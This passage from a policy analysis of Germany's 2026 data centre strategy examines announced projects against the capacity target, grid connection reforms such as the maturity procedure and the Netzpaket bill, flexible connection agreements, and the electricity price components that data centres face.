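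Brandenburg's lead in free grid capacity may not last, because each large campus uses some of the capacity that attracted it. About 80 per cent of the operators and industry experts Borderstep surveyed in 2026 named limited grid connections as the greatest challenge, Börse Online reported.

### How far the known projects go towards the target

Euronews' *Allemagne : près de 100 projets de centres de données pour l'IA* (November 2026) counted almost 100 AI data centre projects in Germany, including a new site in Leipzig. Doubling German capacity requires about 3,000 MW. That is 54 per cent of the nearly 5,500 MW that developers had announced by autumn 2025, or 66 per cent without the 1,000 MW project at Dummerstorf.

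Announcing a data centre commits a company to very little. Developers can apply for power at several sites and build at only one. Grid operators complain that they still have to plan for phantom projects, according to heise online. Projects with a budget and a published timetable are a more reliable basis for comparison.

| Project | Planned capacity | Announced investment | Stage | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
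| Schwarz Digits, Lübbenau | 200 MW at first | €11 billion | Under construction, due at the end of 2027 | November 2025 |
| Deutsche Telekom, Munich | 10–20 MW (estimate) | €1 billion | Running since February 2026 | November 2025 |
| Amazon, Brandenburg | Not published | €7.8 billion by 2040 | Running since January 2026, further expansion planned | May 2024 |
| Google, Dietzenbach and Hanau | Not published | €5.5 billion, 2026–2029, including offices | Hanau running, Dietzenbach planned within the programme | November 2025 |
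| Virtus, Wustermark | 300 MW | €3 billion | In stages, first building planned for 2026 | 2023 |
| Data4, Hanau | 180 MW | About €1 billion | In stages | 2023 |

The projects with a known or estimated capacity total about 700 MW, or 23 per cent of the 3,000 MW. Lübbenau accounts for 7 per cent of the 3,000 MW and is the only one of these projects with both a fixed opening date and a large amount of capacity still under construction.

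How much Google and Amazon would add to this depends on how they spend their €13.3 billion. At the Schwarz Group's cost per megawatt, it would provide about 240 MW. If they spent it all on buildings and technical equipment at the German average cost, it would provide about 950 MW. The six projects together would then supply 32 to 55 per cent of the 3,000 MW. The upper end is unrealistic, because Amazon's programme runs for ten years beyond the target date and both companies also have to buy servers.

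The list leaves out many smaller sites and the established operators' extensions around Frankfurt, so the gap does not prove that Germany will miss the target. Meeting it would still require well over a thousand megawatts from projects that are smaller, less well known or not yet firm. Schwarz Digits allowed two years from groundbreaking to opening on a site with a power connection. At that pace, building would have to begin by about 2028 to finish by 2030, and a developer without such a site would first have to secure land, power and permits.

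Permitting is the hardest stage for outsiders to follow. Companies announce investments and groundbreakings, but a campus usually needs separate permits for successive buildings, so a permit for the first hall at a 300 MW site is little indication of whether the last hall will get one.

The companies announced all six projects before March 2026, so the strategy cannot have caused any of them. Telekom and Amazon had opened their sites by then. The strategy could still help the unfinished projects, for example if faster grid connections let Virtus or Data4 complete their later buildings sooner. Projects announced after March may also have begun independently of the strategy, because developers may have spent years looking for land and power beforehand. A company changing its plans because of a specific measure would be better evidence of the strategy's influence, but few of the measures had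 taken effect by the end of the year.

### Wildberger's appeal and the investors' doubts

In July 2026 Wildberger urged business and investors to see the expansion of data centres as a great opportunity. Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that AI data centres were not growing fast enough for him.

AI investors are held back by the risk of losing money if demand falls short. At Lübbenau's cost per megawatt, a 100 MW AI data centre would cost €5.5 billion, with about €1.4 billion for the building and its technical equipment and €4.1 billion for chips and other hardware. If the hardware lasts five years, it loses about €820 million in value each year. Electricity for running at full load all year would cost around €88 million at an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so an AI operator gains much less from cheap power than from having enough customers.

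Banks lend more readily when a financially strong customer has signed a contract for many years, because this anchor customer guarantees a large part of the income before construction begins. The companies already building secure demand or financing in different ways. The Schwarz Group can use part of its Lübbenau data centre for its own shops and finance it from a retail business with annual sales of more than €170 billion. Google and Amazon fill their data centres with their own cloud services. Colocation operators can rent whole buildings to companies like these. An independent German AI provider has no large retail business or worldwide cloud business behind it, and its likely customers are firms that are still working out how much AI they need.

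The day before the report on Wildberger's appeal, Bitkom published *Unternehmen wollen Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026), a survey of 603 companies with at least 20 employees. For 97 per cent, the location of the servers matters when they choose a cloud provider, and all of those companies would prefer Germany. This seems to show plenty of demand, but a bank cannot lend against a preference as it could against an order, and the preference does not show how much more a company would pay for a German location. A hyperscaler's data centre in Frankfurt would also satisfy this preference.

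Kilian Wagner of Bitkom argues that the data centres will be built whether or not Germany hosts them. He told the press in November that companies and households will use digital services anyway, and that without enough German capacity they will depend on data centres abroad, Börse Online reported. He may well be right about total demand, but if customers can buy the same computing from Sweden or Texas, an investor in a Brandenburg data centre carries the risk that they will.

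The two targets therefore face different problems. Frankfurt's data centres are almost fully let, and operators there mainly lack land and power. For large commercial AI sites, which Germany barely had in 2025, the greater uncertainty is whether they will find customers. Appealing to investors cannot secure a grid connection or an anchor customer. The government could become an anchor customer, as it has promised to do if Germany wins an AI gigafactory.

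## Getting connected to the electricity grid

Most of the operators and experts in Borderstep's 2026 survey consider limited grid connections the greatest challenge. The operators have an interest in saying this because they want faster connections, but others report the same problem. Some new data centres will not get a connection until 2032 or later, according to Neidlein's *Anschlüsse für neue Rechenzentren teils erst ab 2032* (2026).

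In the strategy, the government promised new procedures for allocating capacity in the transmission and distribution grids, model contracts for flexible connections, and common technical requirements. On 1 December 2026, the transmission operators announced the results of their first round under a new procedure. Much of the rest depends on a federal grid connection bill, the *Netzpaket*, on which the Bundestag was due to vote on 11 December.

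### From application to connection

A developer first has to work out which voltage level the site needs, because this determines which company to apply to. Four transmission operators (50Hertz, Amprion, TenneT and TransnetBW) run the extra-high-voltage grid, which carries power across the country at 220 and 380 kilovolts. Below it, 851 distribution operators run the regional and local grids, 65 of them at high voltage, usually 110 kilovolts. A data centre of a few megawatts can use medium voltage. Larger ones often need high voltage, and some of the largest connect at the transformers between the high-voltage and extra-high-voltage grids.

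The developer then applies, stating the location, the maximum power and the date. The operator simulates the power flows to check whether the grid can carry the new load without overloading any line, even if another line or a transformer failed. Because customers share these lines, the result depends on how much capacity the operator has already promised to others.

If the grid has enough spare capacity, the operator offers a connection and reserves the capacity while the developer arranges permits and financing. If it doesn't, the developer can wait for new lines and transformers, look for another site or accept less power.

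In the last step, the developer builds a substation on its site and the operator connects it to the grid, which may require only a short line. Reinforcing the grid behind that line takes much longer. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Energiewirtschaftsrechts* (2026), the grid connection bill, says that expanding distribution grids often takes eight to twelve years. By comparison, Schwarz Digits allowed about two years to build its data centre in Lübbenau. A developer that has to wait for grid expansion is therefore unlikely to open its data centre by 2030, even if it builds quickly.

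Even in the Rhineland's lignite district, which investors value for its strong power lines, businesses wait up to 15 years for a grid connection, according to *Rheinisches Revier* (Jendrischik, 2026). The lines help sites right beside them, but a business a few kilometres away may still depend on a regional grid with no spare capacity.

### Reserved power and used power

A grid operator has to keep a customer's full contracted power available, even if the customer rarely draws it. Data centres draw much less than this on average. They used 21 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, which equals an average load of 2.4 GW. The computers drew about 1.7 GW of that, or 56 per cent of the 2,980 MW installed.

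The 56 per cent figure is correct only if the capacity and electricity figures cover the same installations. The 2,980 MW include about 800 MW in single racks and small server rooms. If the 21 TWh excluded these, the remaining 2,180 MW would be running at about 77 per cent. Bitkom's electricity figure for 2026 includes smaller installations, so 56 per cent is probably more accurate.

At the average PUE, a site with 100 MW of computers needs a connection of about 143 MW and draws about 80 MW on average. The grid operator can't simply give the other 63 MW to a neighbour, because the site may need them on a hot afternoon when all its computers are busy, or two years later when its colocation customers have filled their racks. But if grid operators reserve the maximum for every customer, they turn away new applicants even though the lines are rarely full.

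Under the bill, grid operators could take back some of this capacity. If a customer has left part of its contracted power unused for more than five years and will probably never need it, the operator could reduce the contracted amount to the highest level measured in those five years, with twelve months' notice. The operator would have to take account of planned growth, backup needs and investments already ordered. This would protect colocation sites that are still filling up, but customers hoarding capacity could also use these grounds to argue for keeping it.

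Bitkom expects data centres' electricity consumption to grow from about 23 TWh in 2026, equal to the use of 6.5 million households, to 35 to 38 TWh in 2030 and 56 to 70 TWh in 2035, Börse Online reported. Their average load would rise from 2.6 GW in 2026 to between 4.0 and 4.3 GW in 2030 and between 6.4 and 8.0 GW in 2035. In 2025 data centres used 4 per cent of Germany's electricity. Their expected consumption in 2035 would be 11 to 13 per cent of the 2025 national total.

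The government's target implies slightly more electricity use than Bitkom's forecast. If Germany reaches 5,960 MW in 2030 and the computers run at the same share of their maximum as in 2026, with the same overhead, data centres will use about 41 TWh. A grid planner who relies on Bitkom's forecast would prepare for fewer data centres than the government wants. Planners also have to provide for the maximum load. At 56 per cent use, an average load of 8 GW in 2035 would require connections for about 14 GW.

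### Why first come, first served failed

Until 2026, grid operators mostly handled applications in the order they arrived. Germans call this the *Windhundprinzip*, or greyhound principle, because the fastest wins. It works well enough when capacity is plentiful and most applicants go on to build.

Large batteries ended that. Their owners buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. By summer 2026, the four transmission operators had requests to connect about 250 GW of batteries, and transmission and distribution operators together had requests for about 400 GW. Germany's peak demand is around 80 GW. The government expects that developers can build only a fraction of these projects.

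A battery needs little land and can be built near almost any substation, so a developer can apply in many places and build wherever it first gets capacity. When capacity is allocated in order of application, developers benefit from applying early, even without land or financing.

Suppose a substation has 300 MW to spare. On Monday, two battery developers without land apply for 150 MW each, and on Tuesday a company with a building permit applies for a 100 MW data centre. The operator reserves all 300 MW for the batteries and tells the data centre company to wait for a new transformer. If the battery developers give up two years later, the data centre company has lost two years, and the operator may have planned an extension that nobody needs. The government concedes in the bill that operators lacked criteria for distinguishing serious projects from speculative ones.

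### The transmission operators' new procedure

At the end of 2025, the German government removed large batteries from the power plant connection ordinance (KraftNAV), which dates from 2007 and sets out how large power stations connect to the grid. It did this so that batteries could no longer block connections for years under a procedure meant for power stations. The government calls the change a first short-term step in the strategy.

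The four transmission operators then replaced the first-come, first-served "greyhound principle" with a maturity procedure (*Reifegradverfahren*). They collect applications over a set period, compare them, and offer the available capacity to the most advanced projects. They assess how far each project has got and how long it is likely to take, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's grid operators grant 23 GW in new connections* (2026).

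In the first round, 346 projects applied for a total of 156 GW. The transmission system operators offered connections to 54 of them, totalling 23 GW. The news report *54 neue Netzanschlüsse im ersten Reifegradverfahren der Übertragungsnetzbetreiber vergeben* (2026) gives the number of batteries and data centres among them.

| Offers in the first round | Projects | Capacity | Average per project |
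|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 35 | 12.4 GW | 354 MW |
| Data centres | 12 | 5.6 GW | 467 MW |
| Others, including hydrogen plants and large industrial sites | 7 | About 5 GW | About 710 MW |
| Total | 54 | 23 GW | 426 MW |

The connections for the twelve data centre projects total 5.6 GW. If cooling and other overhead add 20 per cent to the computers' load, these connections could supply about 4,700 MW of computers. Germany needs only about 2,600 MW more to meet its overall target for 2030, so on paper these projects alone could be enough.

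In practice the twelve projects will probably contribute much less by 2030. The developers still have to accept the offers, raise the money and build, and the average project is more than twice the size of the first stage in Lübbenau. Sites this big open in stages and take years to fill. If many of the twelve have to wait until 2032 for power, those projects will add nothing to the 2030 figure. The offers are better evidence that the grid will allow growth in the early 2030s.

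Batteries still received more than half of the capacity, because a battery project with land and money can be as mature as a data centre. At 50Hertz, whose grid covers Brandenburg and the rest of eastern Germany, batteries accounted for 141 of 179 requests. In October, before the results were out, the economics ministry was planning to secure connections for data centres and industry by law, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany to secure transmission grid connections for data centres and industry* (2026).

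The August version of the bill already goes some way towards this. Transmission operators could give priority to certain applications and keep capacity free for others they expect. They could consider seven things:

- the security of the electricity system
- legal targets for expanding generation, storage or consumption
- the planning scenarios that the Bundesnetzagentur has approved
- the needs of neighbouring and lower-level grids
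- whether several customers can share a connection point
- whether planners have designated the land
- whether the project depends on a particular location

None of these criteria mentions data centres. The goal of doubling capacity would not count as a legal target, because the strategy has no force of law. Data centre developers would have a stronger case if they chose land that planners had already designated, or if the approved scenarios assumed rapid growth.

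The four operators would have to submit a joint procedure to the Bundesnetzagentur by 1 January 2027. If the agency demanded changes, the operators would have two months to make them, and they would have to apply the final rules within three months of approval. They could build on the maturity procedure, which makes the short deadline easier to meet. The workload may be a bigger problem, because the government assumed in its cost estimate that the four operators would assess a total of 160 applicants a year, and the first round alone brought more than twice as many.

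### Who else wants the capacity

Data centres compete for grid connections with factories, large heat pumps, batteries, charging stations and telecommunications networks. There is a reasonable case for connecting each of them. A factory that replaces its gas furnaces with electric ones usually can't move, and its existing jobs may depend on the connection. A large heat pump has to stand near the heating network it supplies, and it draws most of its power in winter, when other demand is also high. Data centres run around the clock, so they take up grid capacity at every hour, including when demand is highest.

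The effect of batteries on the grid is harder to judge. A battery that stops charging when the local grid is full takes up little scarce capacity and can relieve the grid by feeding power back. But owners charge and discharge according to the electricity price, which is the same everywhere in Germany. If the price is low because the wind is blowing in the north, batteries in the south may start charging when the lines from north to south are full. The 12.4 GW that went to batteries may therefore still leave some room for data centres, depending on the conditions in the battery contracts.

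The bill would also prevent grid operators from refusing a battery at an existing connection for lack of capacity if the site's maximum power stayed the same. A data centre could then add a battery to cover its own peaks in demand.

The government does not rank these users in the strategy. It says grid planners should take data centres into account early and both sides should be open about their plans. A fixed ranking would be hard to defend because location matters more for some data centres than for others. A company can train an AI model in many places, but a cloud provider expanding its Frankfurt region needs power near Frankfurt. Of the seven criteria in the bill, dependence on a location seems the fairest way to decide between a data centre and a factory.

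### Distribution grids

Most data centres connect to a distribution grid, so the reform at this level affects more of them. The government promised proposals for better procedures, more openness about free capacity, and reservations that last only as long as a project makes progress. The bill covers all three, though with gaps.

Transmission operators and high-voltage distribution operators, 69 companies in total, would have to publish maps of free capacity at their substations and update them every month. Developers could not claim the capacity shown on a map, but they would know where to ask. Today, developers may file several applications to find a suitable site, and each one takes the operator hours of work.

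From 2028, anyone planning a medium-voltage connection of at least 135 kW could also make an online enquiry. The answer would give the nearest suitable connection point and a more distant one with enough capacity, with a rough cost for the line to each. By the government's own rough estimate, only about 20 per cent of medium-voltage applications currently lead to a connection, and online enquiries would raise this to 50 per cent. Operators would then handle 16,000 applications a year instead of 40,000 for the same 8,000 connections.

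The distribution operators would also have to agree on common rules for reserving capacity. Each reservation would last for a limited period, and to renew it, a developer would have to prove progress, for instance with a land purchase and later a building permit. The operators could charge for reservations, which would make it expensive to hold capacity for a project that may never happen.

These reservation rules would cover medium voltage and the transformers directly above and below it, but not the high-voltage grid, where larger data centres often connect. A 5 MW server hall would probably have to prove its progress, while a 100 MW campus on a 110-kilovolt line would not fall under the common rules. This is a serious gap, because one large idle project can block as much capacity as twenty small ones. The rules would also come late, since operators would have a year after the law's publication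 to draft them and the Bundesnetzagentur would then have to approve them. If the law is published in early 2027, the rules are unlikely to apply before spring 2028.

Some operators are moving sooner. Netze BW, a large distribution operator in Baden-Württemberg, is giving up the first-come, first-served rule (the "greyhound principle") for connections from 950 kW, according to the news report *Netze BW führt Reifegradverfahren für Netzanschluss von Anlagen ab 950 Kilowatt* (2026). Its new procedure resembles that of the transmission operators and also covers standalone batteries. The bill would allow every distribution operator to adopt the transmission operators' priorities, including at high voltage. The government expects the 208 operators with more than 30,000 customers to do so. But because adoption would be optional, a developer looking for sites in several regions could still face different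 rules in each.

Every operator would have to tell applicants the status of their application within two months and, if it had not yet decided, send an update every three months. There would be no deadline for the connection itself, which Jendrischik criticises in his article on the Rhineland. *Netzbetreiber wie Westnetz haben keinen Grund zur Eile* (Jendrischik, 2026) argues more generally that grid operators gain nothing from working faster and that the bill changes little about this. He has a point, since each operator has a monopoly in its area. A connection deadline would not help where equipment such as a transformer is missing, but it could speed up the many cases in which the grid has room and the applicant is only waiting for an answer.

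### Flexible connection agreements

A flexible connection agreement lets a site open before the grid can supply all the power the site will eventually need. In return, the customer accepts a limit on how much power it can draw, at certain times or permanently. The Bundestag created the legal framework for these agreements in 2025 with a package of energy law changes, the *Stromspitzen-Paket*.

For example, a planned data centre might need 100 MW, including 20 per cent on top of the computers' load for cooling and other overhead. The local grid has only 40 MW to spare, but the grid operator plans a new transformer and later a new line, each adding 30 MW. Under an ordinary contract for 100 MW, the developer would have to wait for both, whereas a flexible contract would let it open the first building now and expand as grid capacity is added.

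| State of the grid | Guaranteed power | Computers this can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 MW | 33 MW |
| With the new transformer | 70 MW | 58 MW |
| With the new transformer and the new line | 100 MW | 83 MW |

This suits colocation companies particularly well because their customers fill the racks gradually, so a site that takes four years to fill does not need 100 MW on its first day.

The contract can also let the site draw more than 40 MW whenever the grid has room. Suppose the grid lacks room for 500 hours a year. The site could then use 100 MW for 8,260 hours but would have to drop to 40 MW for the other 500. At most it would lose 60 MW for 500 hours, or 30 gigawatt-hours, which is 3.4 per cent of what it would use at full power all year.

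Whether such a small loss is acceptable depends on what the data centre is used for. A company training an AI model can save its progress, pause and continue later, although its expensive chips then stand idle, but a payment system can't pause. An operator with such critical customers could serve them using only the guaranteed 40 MW or cover the shortfall with batteries. Replacing 60 MW for four hours would require 240 megawatt-hours of storage. Some companies want to generate the missing power with gas, which conflicts with the strategy's aim of fully renewable supply.

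The bank financing the project will care most about the guaranteed 40 MW. It will also want to know how often the grid operator may reduce the power, how much notice it must give, when the next stage comes and who bears the cost if the new line is late. The law does not regulate these contracts in detail, so each developer has to negotiate with each grid operator. The government therefore promised to push for model agreements as an industry standard.

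The bill contains no such model, but it would let the Bundesnetzagentur set conditions for flexible connections, which could still lead to standard terms. According to Neidlein, new rules and direct-current pilot projects are supposed to make the distribution of grid capacity more flexible by 2027.

The bill would also make flexible agreements less voluntary. Where capacity is demonstrably short, transmission operators could refuse any other kind of connection, provided the Bundesnetzagentur had approved the limit on the customer's power. Applicants could avoid this by paying for the necessary grid expansion. A hyperscaler may be able to afford that, but a smaller German provider probably can't.

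### Sudden load changes and technical requirements

Grid operators worry about how quickly AI data centres' power use can change, as well as how much power they use. Supply and demand have to match at every moment to keep the grid's frequency close to 50 hertz. An ordinary data centre serves thousands of customers whose demand peaks at different times, which partly evens out its power use. In AI training, thousands of chips work on the same task, pausing together to exchange results before they continue, so the site's power use can rise and fall sharply within seconds. If the task crashes, much of the load disappears at once.

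A fault in the grid can have a similar effect. When lightning strikes a line and the voltage drops briefly, a data centre's protection system may switch the computers to batteries. If many sites do this at once, the grid suddenly has too much power. Continental Europe's grid operators hold reserves for an unexpected loss of 3,000 MW of generation or load. Six or seven data centres of the average size in the first maturity round would add up to that amount. Many German data centres are clustered around Frankfurt, which makes them more likely to disconnect together than if they were far apart.

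Technical requirements can reduce both risks. Grid operators could limit how fast a site may change its power use and require it to stay connected through short voltage drops. Developers could meet such limits with batteries on site or with software that staggers the chips' work. Common rules would let them design a site once and build it in several regions.

In the strategy, the government calls on high-voltage and extra-high-voltage grid operators to develop these requirements with the industry as quickly as possible, ideally for the whole EU. The requirements would then become part of Germany's technical connection rules and the EU's network codes. The government notes that the fast load changes come mainly from commercial data centres, not scientific ones.

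It set no date for this work, and the grid connection bill contains no technical requirements for data centres. The twelve projects with new transmission offers could face extra costs as a result. Their developers have to order transformers and backup systems years before opening, and they may have to add equipment to finished designs if the requirements come after those orders. Waiting could also cause problems for the grid, because data centres run for decades and are easiest to adapt before construction.

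### The grid connection bill

The economics ministry (Bundeswirtschaftsministerium) was already working on a bill when the cabinet adopted the data centre strategy, which promises to "submit proposals" on allocation. The ministry's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Energiewirtschaftsrechts* (2026) is dated 13 January. The Bundestag had asked for a draft by the end of March.

The cabinet approved the bill on 29 July, according to the wind power association BWE (2026). In October the coalition called off a vote planned for that month because the parties had not agreed, as Wiedemann (2026) reported in *EEG und Netzpaket werden länger verhandelt*. The parties announced a compromise on 30 November.

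The dispute was mainly about wind and solar power. When lines are full, grid operators order wind and solar parks to reduce their output, and compensate them for doing so. Under the July version, new parks in overloaded areas would have had to give up part of this compensation to get a connection. In a parliamentary lobby register entry, *Gesetz zur Synchronisierung des Anlagenzubaus mit Netzausbau sowie zur Verbesserung des Netzanschlussverfahrens* (2026), the Hanover utility enercity objected that an earlier draft of the reform would shift responsibility from grid operators to investors and harm northern Germany.

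The coalition dropped the waiver. Instead, new parks must limit how much power they feed into the grid (Jendrischik, 2026, *EEG-Novelle und Netzpaket*). For solar parks the limit is 70 per cent of capacity, or 50 per cent for seven years where the grid is especially full. Grid operators must expand the grid in those places during the seven years. The economics ministry tried until early December to talk CDU and CSU members out of the changes, according to Wiedemann (2026, *Unionsfraktion weist Reiches EEG-Grätsche zurück*). It delivered the final wording only on the evening of 7 December, four days before the planned vote. The dispute mattered little to data centre developers, but the same bill contained the new connection rules they were waiting for.

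In October, the ministry was planning a guaranteed share of connections for data centres and industry. Jendrischik's summary of the compromise does not mention one. Unless the coalition added one elsewhere, data centres will have to rely on the general criteria for priority.

The most important objection for data centres came from the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. Its opinion, due by 25 September, criticised the bill for containing no real measures to speed up grid expansion, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesrat übt Kritik am Netzpaket*. The environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe also called for faster expansion after the compromise. The criticism is largely justified, because better maps, stricter reservations and flexible contracts share out limited capacity, and every data centre that moves up the queue makes another applicant wait longer. These measures do help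 operators use the existing grid more fully, which may be the only quick gain available before 2030.

The compromise's one change to construction is that grid operators are to put new power lines on pylons more often instead of burying them, which is usually cheaper and faster. Expansion projects often take eight to twelve years, so even a much quicker line begun in 2027 would probably not carry power until after 2030.

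## Electricity prices

Electricity is a data centre's largest operating cost, according to the German government. Bitkom's *Rechtsgutachten* (2026) puts it at about half of the total. The government concedes in its strategy that German electricity prices are in the upper third internationally, but promises only to "strive for" competitive prices.

By December 2026, the strategy's three price measures had brought data centres little relief. The Bundestag had reduced the federal subsidy for the transmission grid, data centres still received no compensation for carbon costs, and the reform of grid fees was unfinished. The largest new relief, a one-year cut in electricity tax, was not among the strategy's 28 measures.

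### What a kilowatt-hour costs

The price of electricity covers the power itself, grid fees, and taxes and levies. A data centre with an average load of 50 MW uses 438 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, so a change of one cent per kilowatt-hour changes its annual bill by €4.38 million.

Premiumpresse's *Netzentgelte* gives an average grid fee of 3.54 cents in 2027 for customers connected to the extra-high-voltage grid or the transformers directly below it. The table adds an assumed purchase price of 9 cents, close to the 2025 German wholesale average, and an estimated 1.5 cents for levies, which fund costs such as connecting offshore wind farms.

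| Part of the price in 2027 | Cents per kWh | Yearly cost for 438 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| Power (assumed) | 9.0 | €39.4 million |
| Grid fee | 3.54 | €15.5 million |
| Levies (estimated) | 1.5 | €6.6 million |
| Electricity tax at the EU minimum | 0.05 | €0.2 million |
| Total | 14.1 | €61.7 million |

Most data centres connect to a distribution grid, where fees are usually higher and vary by grid operator. The purchase price is the most uncertain item. If it were 7 cents instead of 9, the site would save almost €9 million a year.

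### Prices in other countries

Germany's wholesale price is higher than France's or Sweden's because coal and gas plants often set it. France relies mainly on nuclear power, and northern Sweden has more hydropower than it can use or easily send south. The averages below are for 2024. Prices have changed since then, partly because of the crisis in the Middle East, but the differences between the power systems remain.

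| Market | Wholesale price in 2024, cents per kWh | Saving on 438 GWh compared with Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7.9 | – |
| France | 5.8 | €9 million |
| Stockholm region | 3.6 | €19 million |
| Northern Sweden | 2.5 | €24 million |

Wholesale prices exclude grid fees and taxes, which can change how countries compare. Sweden, for example, abolished its electricity tax relief for data centres in 2023, and the full tax of 3 to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour cancels much of its price advantage. American industrial customers paid an average of about 8 US cents (7.5 euro cents) in 2024, including grid costs. That is roughly half the German total in the example, although prices vary widely between states.

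### Federal money for renewables and the grid

The government's first measure is to continue two payments. One is for renewable energy support, which the federal budget has funded since mid-2022 and which the government has promised to keep funding. Customers previously paid for this support through a surcharge on their bills, which was 6.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2021. At that rate, the surcharge would add €28 million a year to the example bill.

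The other payment is a subsidy to the four transmission operators, which deduct it from their costs before calculating their fees. Suppliers must pass the saving on to customers, according to Munich Airport's *Zuschuss zu den Übertragungsnetzkosten 2026*. Without the subsidy, the average fee in 2027 would be 6.52 cents instead of 3.54, Premiumpresse reports. The subsidy is therefore worth about €13 million a year to the example site.

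In July 2026 the government was planning to reduce its subsidy for grid fees because it had to save money (Hoenig's *Womit Stromkunden 2027 bei den Netzentgelten rechnen müssen* (2026)). On 12 November the Bundestag lowered the subsidy from €6.5 billion to about €5.53 billion a year for 2027 to 2029 (onvista's *Geringerer Bundeszuschuss zu Netzentgelten* (2026)). If the effect on fees is proportional to the size of the subsidy, the reduction costs the example site about half a cent per kilowatt-hour, or €2.3 million a year.

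The government has technically kept its promise, since the strategy did not include an amount. Operators now know what the subsidy will be for three years, but a data centre that opens in 2029 will run for decades after the guarantee ends.

### Compensation for carbon costs

Power stations that burn coal or gas must buy an EU emission allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they add this cost to the price of their electricity. When such a plant sets the market price, all buyers pay more, including those with contracts for renewable power. Data centres will therefore pay this cost even though they must use renewable power.

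Electricity price compensation (*Strompreiskompensation*) refunds part of this cost to selected industries. The state multiplies a company's electricity consumption by a standard amount of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and by the allowance price. It then applies an efficiency factor, so that wasteful plants don't receive more, and refunds a share of the result.

Suppose the standard amount is 0.6 tonnes per megawatt-hour, an allowance costs €75, the efficiency factor is 80 per cent and the state refunds 75 per cent. The example site would receive €27 per megawatt-hour, or about €11.8 million a year. This would lower its bill by almost a fifth.

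The scheme is meant to stop companies from moving production out of the EU to avoid carbon costs. It covers industries that use a lot of electricity and face strong international competition, such as steel, aluminium and some chemicals. The European Commission lists these industries in an annex to its state aid guidelines and can recognise others that prove they exceed the thresholds. The German government can therefore lobby for data centres to be included but cannot admit them itself.

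In July 2026 the European Commission approved extending the German scheme to more industries. Bavaria's economics minister, Hubert Aiwanger, welcomed the decision in the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *EU-Kommission genehmigt erweiterten Beihilferahmen* (2026). Nothing by December indicated that the added industries included data centres.

Data centres only partly fit the purpose of the scheme, which is to stop companies from moving abroad to avoid the EU's carbon price. They can move to cheaper places, and the government names Scandinavia, the United Arab Emirates and parts of the United States as regions attracting them. But if a data centre were built in Sweden instead of Germany, Germany would lose an investment, while the data centre would still be in the EU and subject to the same carbon price.

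### The reform of grid fees

The Bundesnetzagentur is redesigning the fees that pay for Germany's electricity grids, which cost about €37 billion a year. The reform, called AgNes (*Allgemeine Netzentgeltsystematik Strom*), became necessary because a European Court of Justice ruling forced the Bundestag to repeal the existing rules from the end of 2028. The agency set out its plans in May in *BNetzA präsentiert erstmals ein Gesamtkonzept für zukünftige Netzentgelte Strom ab 2029* (2026).

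Large customers currently pay for their highest load of the year and for each kilowatt-hour. From 2029, anyone using more than 100,000 kilowatt-hours a year would order capacity in advance and pay for it whether or not they used it. They would still pay for each kilowatt-hour, with a surcharge on consumption above the ordered capacity.

The effect on data centres would depend on how much of their ordered capacity they use. At a hypothetical price of €100 per kilowatt per year, a site with an average load of 50 MW would pay €6 million a year if it ordered 60 MW. A colocation operator with the same load that ordered 90 MW for future customers would pay €9 million. It could order less at first, but would have to pay the surcharge if its customers filled their racks sooner than expected.

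The discount for steady consumption (*Bandlast*) can be worth even more. Under the current rules, a customer that uses more than 10 GWh a year can save up to 80 per cent of its grid fee, or even more, if it draws power very evenly. To qualify, it must use at least as much electricity in a year as it would in 7,000 hours at its peak load. The example site would qualify if its load never rose above about 62 MW, and could then save up to €12.4 million a year.

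The Bundesnetzagentur plans to extend this grid fee discount until the end of 2031, but only for existing customers. The agency will decide in 2027 what replaces the discount. A company planning a data centre for 2029 or later therefore cannot yet calculate its grid fees and may have to compete with older sites that still receive the discount.

In the strategy, the government asks the agency to take data centres into account if they use power flexibly or supply waste heat. Flexibility fits the reform well, since the agency wants customers to respond more to the state of the grid. The argument for waste heat is weaker, because heating homes with it saves fuel but relieves the grid only where it replaces electric heating.

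The industry is cautious about flexibility. The German Datacenter Association wants incentives only where operators can shift their consumption without endangering their service, and it wants transitional rules that protect investments. Bitkom is lobbying for the debate over grid fees to take account of data centres' special role, according to its entry in the parliamentary lobby register, *Besondere Rolle von Rechenzentren in der Debatte um Netzentgelte beachten* (2025).

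The agency's May concept contained no special rule for data centres. The consultation on the full draft ran until 18 September, according to the energy storage association BVES (2026). The agency intended to finish by the end of the year but was still planning changes in late November, according to the news report *Bundesnetzagentur plant weitere Änderungen in der finalen AgNes-Festlegung* (2026).

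### Electricity tax and the industrial power price

Bitkom asked for a lower electricity tax or an industrial power price for data centres when it presented its market figures on 3 November, Börse Online reported. Two weeks later the coalition agreed to lower the tax for all consumers from 1 January 2027 (Rundschau Online, *Ab 1. Januar*, 2026). The new rate is the European minimum, according to *Stromsteuer sinkt ab 2027*.

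Manufacturers already paid the minimum rate of 0.05 cents, while data centres paid the standard 2.05 cents. The cut will save the example site about €8.8 million in 2027, far more than it loses through the smaller grid subsidy.

The coalition limited the electricity tax cut to one year because it lacked the money for more (Schwarzwälder Bote, *Vorerst nur 2027*, 2026). The Bundestag's finance committee approved the cut on 25 November (Leersch, *Finanzausschuss stimmt Stromsteuersenkung zu*, 2026), and the Bundestag passed the 2027 budget two days later. A one-year cut helps data centres that are already running but gives investors little reason to build new ones, which would probably open after the cut had expired.

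The industrial power price, a separate scheme, refunds part of the electricity costs of energy-intensive companies, but data centres are not eligible. The Commission approved the German version on 16 April 2026, with a budget of €3.8 billion over three years (PwC Deutschland's *EU-Kommission genehmigt Strompreisentlastung für energieintensive Unternehmen in Bulgarien, Deutschland und Slowenien* (2026)).

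The discount can reach 50 per cent of the wholesale price, according to stol.it's *EU-Kommission macht Weg frei für Industriestrompreis*. It applies to at most half of a company's consumption, and the reduced price may not fall below 5 cents. At a wholesale price of 9 cents, the example site would get 4 cents off half its power, or €8.8 million a year. This equals the saving from the tax cut, but recipients of the industrial power price must also invest in cutting their emissions.

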